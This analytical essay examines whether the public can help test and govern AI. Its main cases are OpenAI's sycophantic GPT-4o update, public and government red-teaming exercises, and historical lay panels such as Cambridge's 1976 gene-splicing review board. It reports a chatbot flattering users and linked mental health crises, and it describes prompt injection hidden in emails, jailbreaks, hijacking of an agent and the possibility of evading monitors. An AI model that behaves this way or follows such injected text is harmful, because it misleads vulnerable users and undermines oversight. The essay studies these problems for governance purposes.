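A few of OpenAI's own expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said that this one "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and the company's launch process had no test for it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports a clearer warning. Three of those employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

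Both accounts agree about what happened next. OpenAI chose good numbers over the impressions of a few experienced people and completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

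The fault was common enough that people in the A/B test encountered it, and they rated it well, so a larger trial of the same kind would not have helped. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but not whether they are uneasy about a chatbot that praises everything. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, concedes that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

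Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year; nine went to hospital and three died. For some users the effects lasted weeks or months. These cases show the kind of harm that a weekend of user feedback would miss, though the count can't establish how often the chatbot caused the crisis.

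OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the rate was similar in the spring, a random sample of 10,000 users would almost certainly have included some of them. But the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it could have already had the evidence without noticing.

Slow harms can be tested for. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have been a result of their troubles as well as a cause.

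### The promise of early testing

In its first account, OpenAI promised more ways for users to test models before deployment. Its second account was more specific but also more cautious. OpenAI planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase "in some cases", in which users who wanted to give direct feedback could try a model before launch. It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test results looked good.

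There is little public sign of an alpha phase for ordinary users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it said people would get "ample space to evaluate what's changed", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1 Model With New Personalization Options*, but only after release. VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5* reports that customers on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans could try the model for seven days before it became their default. They had time to prepare, but the model was already going out to everyone else.

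The 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 fell even further short of the promise. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* stated that the models were not available in ChatGPT. That October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) listed trials of new features, such as texting with an AI agent, but no opt-in trial of an unreleased model.

OpenAI may have run an alpha phase at some other time. The words "in some cases" also allowed it to decide that a given launch did not need one.

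### DEF CON and its successors

The best-known attempt to bring the public into red teaming took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models on 21 challenges, from political misinformation to security breaches. They included 220 community college students and others from organisations that Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* describes as "traditionally left out" of the early stages of technological change.

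Participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 2,702 results for judging. According to ITPro Today's summary of the report that followed, it was rather hard to trick chatbots into breaking their own rules but easy to get them to state falsehoods.

The 17,000 conversations came to about 2,200 for each model. By the formula, that many ordinary conversations would have about a 2% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations. The contestants did better than chance on the problems they were looking for, but their event was a poor way to find rare accidents that nobody had thought to include among the challenges.

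Later exercises were often larger or more specialised. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming competitions, held one of the largest, a month-long contest, with Britain's AI Security Institute. It offered $171,800 in prizes to people who could make AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, do any of 44 harmful things. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes another Gray Swan contest in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Participants hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email.

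Singapore's technology regulator, the IMDA, focused on languages and cultures that Western testing tends to leave out. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) covers two rounds in late 2024, one for invited experts and one for online volunteers, who looked for cultural stereotypes in four models.

| Exercise | Testers | Attempts or submissions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 2,702 results submitted |
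| Singapore, in person, 2024 | 54 experts | 2,209 responses flagged | 1,335 accepted |
| Singapore, online, 2024 | 308 volunteers | 3,104 responses flagged | 1,887 accepted |
| Gray Swan and the British institute, 2025 | Open to the public | 1.8 million attempts on 22 models | 62,000 successes |
| Gray Swan contest analysed by CAISI | Over 400 | Over 250,000 attempts on 13 models | At least one success against every model |

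These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the models or the testers, because each exercise counted something different. The Gray Swan contests counted attacks that made an agent do something harmful, while a success in Singapore could be a biased answer to a harmless question, such as which Chinese city is the richest.

The IMDA told its experts to write as ordinary users with no bad intentions, and they still got biased answers, usually with a single prompt. About 69% of the successful attempts were in regional languages rather than English. The testers' fluency may explain part of that gap, but few developers employ people who would notice an ethnic stereotype in Thai.

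IMDA held another challenge in January 2026. More than 80 invited experts from 14 countries tried to extract hidden information from simulated apps, first in English and then in their own languages. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) found that three of the four main kinds of attack worked more often in the regional languages, while the fourth, which played on social and cultural norms, worked more often in English. Vietnamese testers quickly found a weakness in their own language, but the same approach didn't produce comparable results in others such as Malay. The apps ran on two fairly small models, so the strongest commercial systems might resist these attacks better.

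CAISI's analysis suggests that developers can also learn from faults found in each other's models. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, while attacks developed against weaker models transferred less well to more robust ones.

### Experts and volunteers

The 2024 Singapore challenge allows a rough comparison between expert and volunteer testers. Trained annotators accepted 60% of the responses that the experts flagged as biased and 61% of those that the volunteers flagged, so the volunteers were about as good at recognising a biased answer. But each expert found about 25 biased answers, compared with six for each volunteer.

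The two groups worked under different conditions, though. The experts worked together for half a day, while the volunteers could log in whenever they liked over 12 days, and the groups came from partly different countries. The experts were linguists, sociologists and scholars of culture, so the result doesn't show how volunteers would compare with security engineers. The experts had also already listed the biases to look for, which helped the volunteers.

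Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in security, in which public bounty schemes bring in many varied reports and specialist teams find subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

Ordinary people may have a different advantage in that they use products in ways a specialist wouldn't think of. *Reality Check*, a 2025 paper by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, recommends public red teaming partly for this reason. People who experience a harm may also recognise it more easily. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups tried to draw harmful answers out of language models, and 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded. Those figures include no comparison group, so they can't show that other testers would have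 done worse. The work tired participants mentally and emotionally, and one asked to stop ten minutes early.

The organisers' instructions also affect what testers find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then wrote 45 versions of the instructions and used each to generate 100 attacks against five models. Very broad and very specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than those in between. Including examples of harm was associated with more successful attacks, while including explicit definitions of harm was associated with fewer.

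Feffer and colleagues used AI models as the attackers, and people might react differently. But their broader point, that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal, fits the GPT-4o case well, since OpenAI had many tests but none that measured sycophancy.

### What testers found before release

Government testers have found faults that a crowd would probably have missed. In May 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, before ChatGPT Agent launched in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institute got prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally ban the testers' accounts.

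The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI fixed software, changed how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its classifiers. The institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, defeating all of them took sophisticated techniques, and developing such an attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker.

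CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf, but found its two most serious flaws in the version OpenAI had already released. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The team first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. Then it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

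Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models. The institutes found weaknesses before and after deployment, including a jailbreak (a way to bypass the safeguards) that worked on many kinds of harmful requests. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack.

Independent evaluators have had less time. VentureBeat reported that FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent during 40 hours of testing. Its criticism of the design was probably more useful. The safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, and FAR.AI warned that they might all fail if an attacker got past that monitoring.

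In July 2026, in the same period as the unauthorised actions against real software maintainers, the British institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers during its tests of OpenAI's models. The testers hadn't been looking for this problem. OpenAI reports that the institute contained the activity within about an hour. The next day Irregular, another of OpenAI's testing partners, told the company about an incident in its own evaluations.

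Outside testing before release has improved the products, but neither company reports that the findings made it postpone or cancel a launch in 2025. Anthropic said that outside evaluators contributed to its decision to launch Fable 5 in 2026, which could mean that they changed its plans or confirmed them. The outside finding that led to Fable 5 being taken offline came from Amazon's researchers, after the model's public release.

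### Time, secrecy and dependence

Forty hours of testing is one working week, and even a good team will spend some of it learning how the system works. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that continuing collaborations find more than single evaluations do. The ChatGPT Agent case makes this plausible, since early access helped CAISI understand the product, and it found the worst flaws later. But a developer that releases a new model every few weeks may be giving its testers a different system each time.

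Testers also can't always tell others what they find. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST, the US standards agency, in autumn 2024. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make AI systems give harmful food advice, invent nonsensical travel plans or reveal the endings of films. Some of the highest scorers went on to a two-day event in Virginia that October.

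About 40 researchers there found 139 new ways to break AI systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The government never published their report. A participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and hinted that the change of president in January 2025 was the reason. The companies whose systems were tested may still have learned something, but if attacks transfer between models, as CAISI found, other developers could have used the results too.

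Secrecy can help testing. The British institute, UK AISI, could probe OpenAI's safeguards so thoroughly because it saw confidential designs. But the public then has to rely largely on the company's description of the results. When OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the two governments in September 2025, UK AISI directed readers to the companies' own posts.

Few people can do this work without depending on a developer in some way. Kennedy and colleagues observe that most people who can run expert tests at scale work for AI companies. Even the DEF CON report had authors from Cohere and Google, which both develop language models. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* shows that they described their analysis as independent but gave the report to company, government and civil society partners for review before publication.

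An outside group that needs the developer's permission to test the next model may also soften its criticism to keep its access, and readers of a favourable report can't easily tell whether it did. FAR.AI's open criticism of ChatGPT Agent is some evidence that testers can speak frankly, but if a group had lost its access for such criticism, a confidentiality agreement might stop it from saying so.

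## Whether ordinary people can judge technical risks

Testers can list a system's faults, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Supporters of expert testing doubt that lay people can make that decision. The best-known evidence that they can comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in 1976 the city asked a group of residents whether Harvard University could safely splice genes there.

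### Harvard's laboratory

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins DNA from different organisms, often by putting foreign genes into bacteria. In 1974, molecular biologists themselves called for a pause in certain experiments because an altered microbe might escape and cause a new disease. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, which has the second-highest of four levels of physical containment.

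In June 1976 a local newspaper, the *Boston Phoenix*, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Mayor Alfred Vellucci then called a public hearing, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. On 23 June he warned a packed City Hall of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein" (Cambridge Day, 2026). Nobel laureates were on both sides of the debate. Councillor Saundra Graham said that scientists must be badly divided if politicians had to settle the question for them.

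Vellucci also made a more effective argument when he asked the dean of Harvard's public health school how he would feel if the laboratory were in his own town. The dean admitted that he would sympathise with the mayor. Scheffler explains in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that treating the research as a local health problem mattered because Massachusetts cities had broad powers to ban anything that might make residents ill.

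After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. Less hazardous gene splicing continued at Harvard and MIT. The council later extended the moratorium to about seven months in total. It also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the danger.

### Nine residents

The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members. Some people wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) rejected this because the partisans would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists. He rejected that too, because scientists had started the dispute and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who were still undecided.

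He appointed nine residents with no stake in the research. They included a nun who worked at a hospital, a nurse and social worker, a structural engineer, a former councillor and a policy academic. None did gene-splicing research, but they weren't a random sample of the city, and one was a doctor certified in infectious diseases.

Some accounts give the board seven or eight members. Sullivan's letter lists nine, but according to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), the original chairman, the city's health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left eight, led by Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor.

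The board could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and take questions from residents. Over more than four months it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, including federal officials, leading biologists and laboratory technicians, and then deliberated for 25 hours.

Sheldon Krimsky, a policy academic, described the board's reasoning in comments that Park and Thacher printed. He wrote that scientists who called the research free of risk often argued by analogy or extrapolated from little data. Some board members doubted that the results of safety tests done under ideal conditions would apply in an ordinary laboratory. The board also noticed that the national guidelines focused on fast-spreading microbes, although an infection might take years to cause symptoms. It therefore recommended a national register of laboratory workers so that researchers could trace illnesses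 that appeared years later.

### What the city allowed

The board finished its report on 21 December 1976 and the council received it on 5 January 1977, so later accounts date it to either month. The members unanimously recommended allowing P3 research if it followed the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and met several extra conditions.

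The most important condition combined physical with biological containment. Scientists working at the P3 level would have to use an organism at least as safe as "EK2", a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this strict enough for P4 experiments. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, Hayes replied that it added caution without much trouble for researchers. The board had taken the idea from a University of Michigan study, and Hayes said its other conditions also came from groups that had already examined the question. The residents mostly chose between experts' proposals, which is much easier than inventing their own.

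On 7 February the council voted nine to none to put the recommendations into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned anything more hazardous than P3 work with EK2 organisms. It required universities to train laboratory staff, try to monitor whether the bacteria were living in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses. Each university's safety committee had to include a technician and an outside member of the community. A new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

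Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted for the ordinance, though Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci also filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition to it. In 1981 he cast the only vote against extending the rules to private companies. Soon afterwards, according to *From Controversy to Cure*, he attended the opening of the biotechnology company Biogen's laboratory and declared that he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes" (a remark taken from a history of the period).

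Biogen was one of many such companies, and about 130 now hold permits for biological research in the city. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance helped keep the industry there. Scheffler's explanation, in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), is that clear local rules reassured the bankers and property developers who paid for buildings. Cambridge once accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws, and Biogen reminded the city to restore them.

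Nobody knows how much of the industry would have come to Cambridge anyway. The city had Harvard and MIT, whose professors founded some of the companies. The board had also studied university research, not manufacturing. The city's experience suggests that strict rules needn't drive an industry away, but it is weaker evidence that residents' panels attract one.

### Danish consensus conferences

Cambridge improvised its board for one dispute. In the 1980s the Danish Board of Technology, a body set up by parliament, turned a similar idea into a regular procedure, the consensus conference. It usually works like this:

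1. The organisers advertise for volunteers and choose about fifteen, who differ in age, education and work and have no special knowledge of the subject.
2. The panel spends two weekends learning the background and deciding which questions it wants experts to answer.
3. The organisers find experts with different views.
4. At a public meeting lasting several days, the experts give their answers and the panel cross-examines them.
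5. The panel withdraws to write a report, looking for conclusions that all its members can accept. The experts may correct factual errors but can't change the conclusions.
6. The panel presents its report to the press and politicians.

The second step gives the panel more control than a survey or most public meetings, because its members can ask about things the organisers hadn't thought of. Cross-examination also helps them, because someone who can't check a biologist's calculation can still notice when one biologist fails to answer another's objection.

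In 1992 a Danish panel considered the genetic engineering of animals. It called engineering new pets "entirely unacceptable" but thought it ethical to use the same methods to develop a cancer treatment. The Context Institute reports that the panel's conclusions influenced later legislation. The panel had to understand the technology to reach these conclusions, but its distinction between pets and cancer treatment was mainly a moral one, and geneticists have no special authority on moral questions.

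Research on the conferences' influence is less encouraging than that example. Simon Joss, who studied their effect on the Danish parliament in the 1990s, found that reports sometimes fed into members' debates but rarely led directly to a law. An American group copied the method in Boston in 1997, and the political scientist David Guston, who evaluated it independently, found little sign that it had changed policy. A report's influence doesn't show how good it is, though, because a good report can have no effect and politicians may welcome a poor one that agrees with them.

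The quality of the reports is harder to assess. Much of the praise comes from people who run or promote the conferences, and a panel can reach agreement by reasoning well or by wearing down its dissenters.

### Reviews of environmental decisions

It is easy to pick a single case for its outcome. Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford, of the research organisation Resources for the Future, tried to avoid this problem by reviewing American environmental decisions made since 1970. They screened more than 1,800 published case studies and kept 239, on subjects such as cleaning up polluted land and managing forests. Researchers scored each case on over 100 features, usually as low, medium or high, and discarded scores that were little more than guesses.

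Beierle (2000), in *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, explains how they measured the quality of a decision. Four criteria compared it with a likely alternative:

- whether it was more cost-effective;
- whether it made some participants better off and none worse off;
- whether participants or the case's author thought it was better;
- whether it was better by some other measure, such as its scientific basis.

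Another four covered what participants had contributed, namely new information, technical analysis, original ideas or a broader view of the problem.

Of the 172 cases with enough evidence to score, 117 (68%) rated high. In one, a citizens' task force advised the US Department of Energy on cleaning up a nuclear weapons plant at Fernald, Ohio. The department credited the task force with designing a plan that saved taxpayers more than $2 billion.

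The 68% figure doesn't measure how often participation improves a decision, because Beierle had no comparable set of decisions made without it. For any given criterion, most cases also lacked evidence. Only 18 could be scored for cost-effectiveness, for example, and half of those rated high. Participants' own opinions counted as evidence of quality, so a group's satisfaction with its own work could raise its score.

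The review also covers fewer ordinary people than its size suggests. Of the 112 cases with data on participants' expertise, only 17 involved people with little technical training or experience of the issue. One group included two physicists. Beierle and Cayford (2001) report in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* that participants were socially and economically similar to the wider public in only a quarter of cases. The review is therefore much better evidence about local activists, landowners and interest groups than about a panel of ordinary people.

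Expertise seems to have mattered less than one might expect, though. Beierle also scored each process on participants' technical training and access to expert advice, and this score correlated only weakly (0.22) with the quality of the outcome. One reason is that some highly trained groups had hardly any influence on the final decision.

In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government as part of the National Academies, published an assessment of public participation in environmental decisions. It concluded that participation, when done well, improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions, but that a badly run process can do more harm than good. It judged quality largely by whether officials had identified affected people's concerns and the available options, considered the likely effects and uncertainties, used the best available knowledge and taken account of new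 information.

By that standard, participation can improve a decision even if the decision turns out badly, which is sensible when luck plays a large part. But the standard also favours participation, since asking people is an obvious way to identify their concerns. The council drew partly on Beierle and Cayford's work, so the two reviews are not independent. The qualifier "when done well" also leaves open how often organisers run participation well.

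### Nesta's trials with AI tools

Nesta, a British research foundation, has applied a similar method to AI. Its first trial, in May and June 2025, was about Consult, a tool a government team had built to sort responses to public consultations into themes. Civil servants then check the themes and decide which to use.

Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) describes 18 sessions with 144 people in total, half of them online and half in London, Manchester or Newcastle. A recruitment agency looked for a broad mix of participants, who received £70 or £90 each. Over three and a half hours, they watched videos about the tool and its risks, discussed them in small groups and recorded their opinions.

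Nesta ran a second trial that autumn on Magic Notes, which transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. It involved 101 members of the general public and 36 people receiving social care. The general public's answers were much more favourable than those about Consult.

| Judgement after discussion | Consult | Magic Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about using the tool in public services | 60% | 83% |
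| The tool will benefit the service | 67% | 86% |
| Its benefits outweigh its risks | 45% | 74% |
| Comfortable with the level of risk | 42% | 72% |

The participants distinguished between risks. Over half had been very concerned about every risk of AI in general that Nesta mentioned, but they worried much less about Consult, because it did a limited job and people checked its work. However, more than three-quarters remained concerned that someone could manipulate the model with misleading responses, even after hearing how the developers planned to prevent it. One said it sounded like "something they haven't got to grips with".

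That was a fair technical judgement. The developers replied that they were still working with academics to understand the risk and would do red teaming. The participants had picked out one of the weaker answers, although they hadn't discovered the problem themselves, since it was on Nesta's list.

Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports that people receiving care were more likely than others to point out that social workers' handwritten notes were already inaccurate. An expert who tested only the AI tool could easily overlook how it compares with those notes.

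Nesta's director for this work, Kathy Peach, thinks that learning about a specific tool turns people's fears into more practical criticism. In *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision*, she contrasts the sessions with a poll in which 41% of people called AI in the public sector dangerous or unproven, and only 29% saw it as transformative. But the poll asked about AI in general, and people may like a note-taking tool more than they like AI. A better measure of the sessions' effect is a question Nesta asked before and after the first trial. The share who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45%. Participants could have come to understand AI better, or they could have been swayed by three and a half hours of largely reassuring material.

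### Who takes part and what they hear

People who volunteer for a panel may be unusually curious, confident or annoyed. The problem is worse at open meetings. Britain's 2003 *GM Nation?* debate on genetically modified crops attracted many people with firm views. The Danish organisers reduce the problem by choosing a mixture of applicants, but they can still choose only from people who want to take part. Nesta's payments probably brought in people who would never attend a public meeting. Even so, a quarter of its first group came from the North East of England, which has about 4% of Britain's population, while only 3% came from the much larger South East.

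Sullivan avoided volunteers by choosing the members himself. That worked because he seems to have wanted a fair answer. A city manager who wanted Harvard's laboratory built could have used the same power to appoint nine people likely to defer to professors.

Organisers also influence a panel through what they tell it and what they ask. Activists who opposed the research complained in Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides of the Cambridge hearings. The 1997 Boston panel heard three enthusiasts for computers in schools and no critics. Nesta had an independent expert assess each AI tool, but the expert used information from the developer, which also reviewed the video scripts for accuracy and balance. When Nesta asked which safeguards mattered most, all six options assumed that the tool would be in use.

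The Cambridge board was told to consider only public health. Its members wrote that gene splicing also raised "profound philosophical issues" that were beyond their remit and that society should discuss widely. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on the research at the time, later criticised the debate for concentrating on accidents and ignoring deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. The scientists had mostly described the danger as something escaping from a laboratory, and the residents focused on the same danger. A lay panel can question experts' answers effectively and still miss the risks that the experts miss.

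A persuasive expert may also sway a panel more than a correct one. *Cambridge Day* reports that supporters of the research made the more polished case and that the existing data also favoured them, so nobody can tell how much the board was swayed by each. The board's best protection was being able to question well-qualified opponents of the research too. It also had about 100 hours, while Nesta's groups held nine discussions of at most 12 minutes each and relied on videos, which they could not cross-examine.

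### Agreement with scientists

People often cite Cambridge as a success because the residents reached much the same conclusion as most of the scientists. That is a rather unfair test of judgement, because it treats any disagreement with the experts as failure and so leaves a panel no way to add to what the experts concluded.

The reactions at the time are more informative, because the board was praised by people who disagreed with all or part of its decision and so had little reason to flatter it. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, opposed the research and lost, but praised the board for educating itself and exercising "sober judgement". Meselson, on the winning side, was also impressed, although he thought one condition too strict. Park and Thacher wanted the board to go further but still thought it had shown that non-experts could judge experts.

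*Cambridge Day* reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research since then, in Cambridge or anywhere else. The board was therefore right to let the work proceed, and some of its precautions may have been unnecessary. But nobody knew that when the board had to decide, as with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2. The board's requests to monitor workers and trace slow-developing illnesses were reasonable ways to find out.

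I think the evidence is fairly strong that ordinary people can judge whether experts have made a convincing case if, as in Cambridge, they have months to study it, opposing experts to question and a specific proposal to consider. The evidence that a random group can do so in an afternoon is much weaker.

### From one laboratory to a general-purpose model

The Cambridge board had to decide whether certain experiments could take place in certain buildings. A general-purpose AI model has no comparably defined set of uses. It may write a student's essay, advise a patient and look for flaws in a bank's software, and a panel that understood one of these uses might know very little about the others.

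Nesta's results depend heavily on the details of how Consult is used. Participants accepted it partly because it had a narrow task, civil servants checked its themes and it made no decisions. Nesta says the developers should seek the public's acceptance again if they remove the human check or let the tool make recommendations. Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time, but the participants' approval of Consult didn't extend to every other use of GPT-4o, including the long conversations in which some users became unwell.

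The people affected were also easier to identify in Cambridge than they are with a frontier model. An escaped microbe would have threatened the neighbours first, and Sullivan could appoint some of them. No group of nine, or even 144, could represent everyone a frontier model may affect.

A panel could still consider one important use at a time, such as letting a model manage people's bank accounts. It could also set conditions in advance, as the Cambridge board did even though it couldn't predict what scientists would discover. The board set the limit at P3 work with EK2 organisms, required universities to watch for illness, and recommended a permanent committee to review new proposals. A panel on AI could similarly decide what a developer must demonstrate before giving a model a new power, and which warning signs should make the developer stop. Some AI companies have taken a step toward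 this by asking people in public forums about general rules for chatbots. Specialists would still have to run the tests and report honestly whether a model had met the conditions.

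## Whether developers and governments act on what they hear

Even sensible conditions set by a lay panel may change nothing, because developers or governments have to adopt them. In 2003 the British government held a nationwide public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops before deciding whether farmers could grow them commercially. It announced its decision almost eight months after the debate ended, and the debate's effect on that decision is hard to trace.

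### GM Nation?

The government paid for the debate, called *GM Nation?*, but an independent steering board ran it. The board first held workshops in which ordinary people chose the issues, so that officials and campaigners wouldn't frame the questions. Over six weeks that summer, people attended about 675 events, from regional conferences to village hall meetings, and returned about 37,000 feedback forms. Of those who filled in a form, 54% did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances, and only 2% would accept them in all circumstances.

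The board knew that such meetings attract people who already care about the subject, so it also recruited 77 people who had taken little interest in it. They met twice, two weeks apart, and read about GM crops in between. They became more worried about the risks but also more willing to accept some benefits, particularly for medicine and poorer countries.

Academics who evaluated the debate also surveyed a representative sample of the public. About 36% opposed GM food and 13% supported it, while the largest group did neither. The feedback forms were therefore right that the public leaned against GM food, but they overstated how strongly it felt.

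In March 2004 the government announced that it would neither ban GM crops nor approve them in general. It opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape, because farm trials had shown that the way farmers managed them harmed wildlife. It approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions. Within weeks Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

Opponents of GM crops largely got what they wanted, but the farm trials alone could explain the decisions on beet and oilseed rape. The debate may have made ministers more cautious about the maize. It could hardly have done much more, because under European law a country needed evidence of harm to health or the environment, not just public dislike, to refuse a crop. The meetings were also poorly timed, ending three months before the trial results came out.

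### What practitioners told researchers

Companies face fewer legal limits on how they use public advice, but their staff describe other obstacles. Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 12 people, nine of whom worked at AI companies. ChatGPT came out during those months, so the interviews describe the industry just before it became widely known.

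The interviewees mostly approved of public participation but had seen little of it. Companies ran occasional exercises that gave participants no power to decide anything and had little lasting effect. When companies consulted outsiders, they usually chose subject experts. One interviewee said that an exercise in which members of the public discussed AI models in general had lacked focus and that the company hadn't found it useful.

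Another person, at a large company, recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person said a company could talk to a few Black people, hear that they had no objection and conclude that it was being fair.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common such pressure was. But the researchers mostly interviewed people who were already interested in participation, and even they could name few examples. Some companies may have done more than they revealed, because interviewees saw little benefit in publishing their methods and some risk of helping competitors.

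Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with what developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed 130 people who worked on AI and interviewed ten of them. The guidance mostly recommended participation as a way to give affected communities more power over AI and to understand how people would use it. In the survey, only 11% of practitioners cited agency for affected people as a reason for involving outsiders, while 58% wanted to understand what stakeholders needed.

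The survey asked developers about one specific system each had worked on, which made it harder to report good intentions instead of what they had done. About 28% of respondents said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in developing it. For affected people who didn't use the system, the figures were 32% and 11%. Developers were no more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it.

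Outsiders also tended to be involved late, to try a prototype or test whether a product was easy to use. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users to decide what a system was for. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", and Groves and colleagues had heard a similar account two years earlier.

Most of the survey's participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and they worked on many kinds of AI. The results are therefore better evidence about ordinary commercial software than about the few companies that build frontier models.

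### Participation washing

Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed worried about "participation washing", in which an organisation claims to share power with people but really uses them for cheap labour or good publicity. The artists who protested about OpenAI's Sora programme in 2024 made much the same complaint.

A good way to detect a consultation that won't influence the decision is to ask the organisers, before they start, what answer would change their minds. They should be able to describe such an answer and name the person who would act on it. A manager who will accept only one answer would fail this test.

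Participants in *GM Nation?* could have influenced the conditions for growing GM crops, for example by demanding that GM farmers compensate neighbours whose crops they contaminated. But saying that the crops should never be grown couldn't have changed the law, however many people said it. The organisers could have explained this at the start, and some participants might then have focused on compensation.

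A consultation can pass the test without changing anything. If a company would have dropped a feature after strong objections but hears none, it has consulted honestly and can go ahead. A company can also pass the test with a trivial question. If it would let the public choose a chatbot's name, and nothing else, it could truthfully say that their answers mattered.

### Choosing a chatbot's rules

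In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to help write a constitution for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

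Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. One of the removed statements was that the AI should report illegal activity. Their training method couldn't give a model the means to do that, but some participants may have thought it an important question about what the company should build.

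Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chance that a member of each group would agree with it:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

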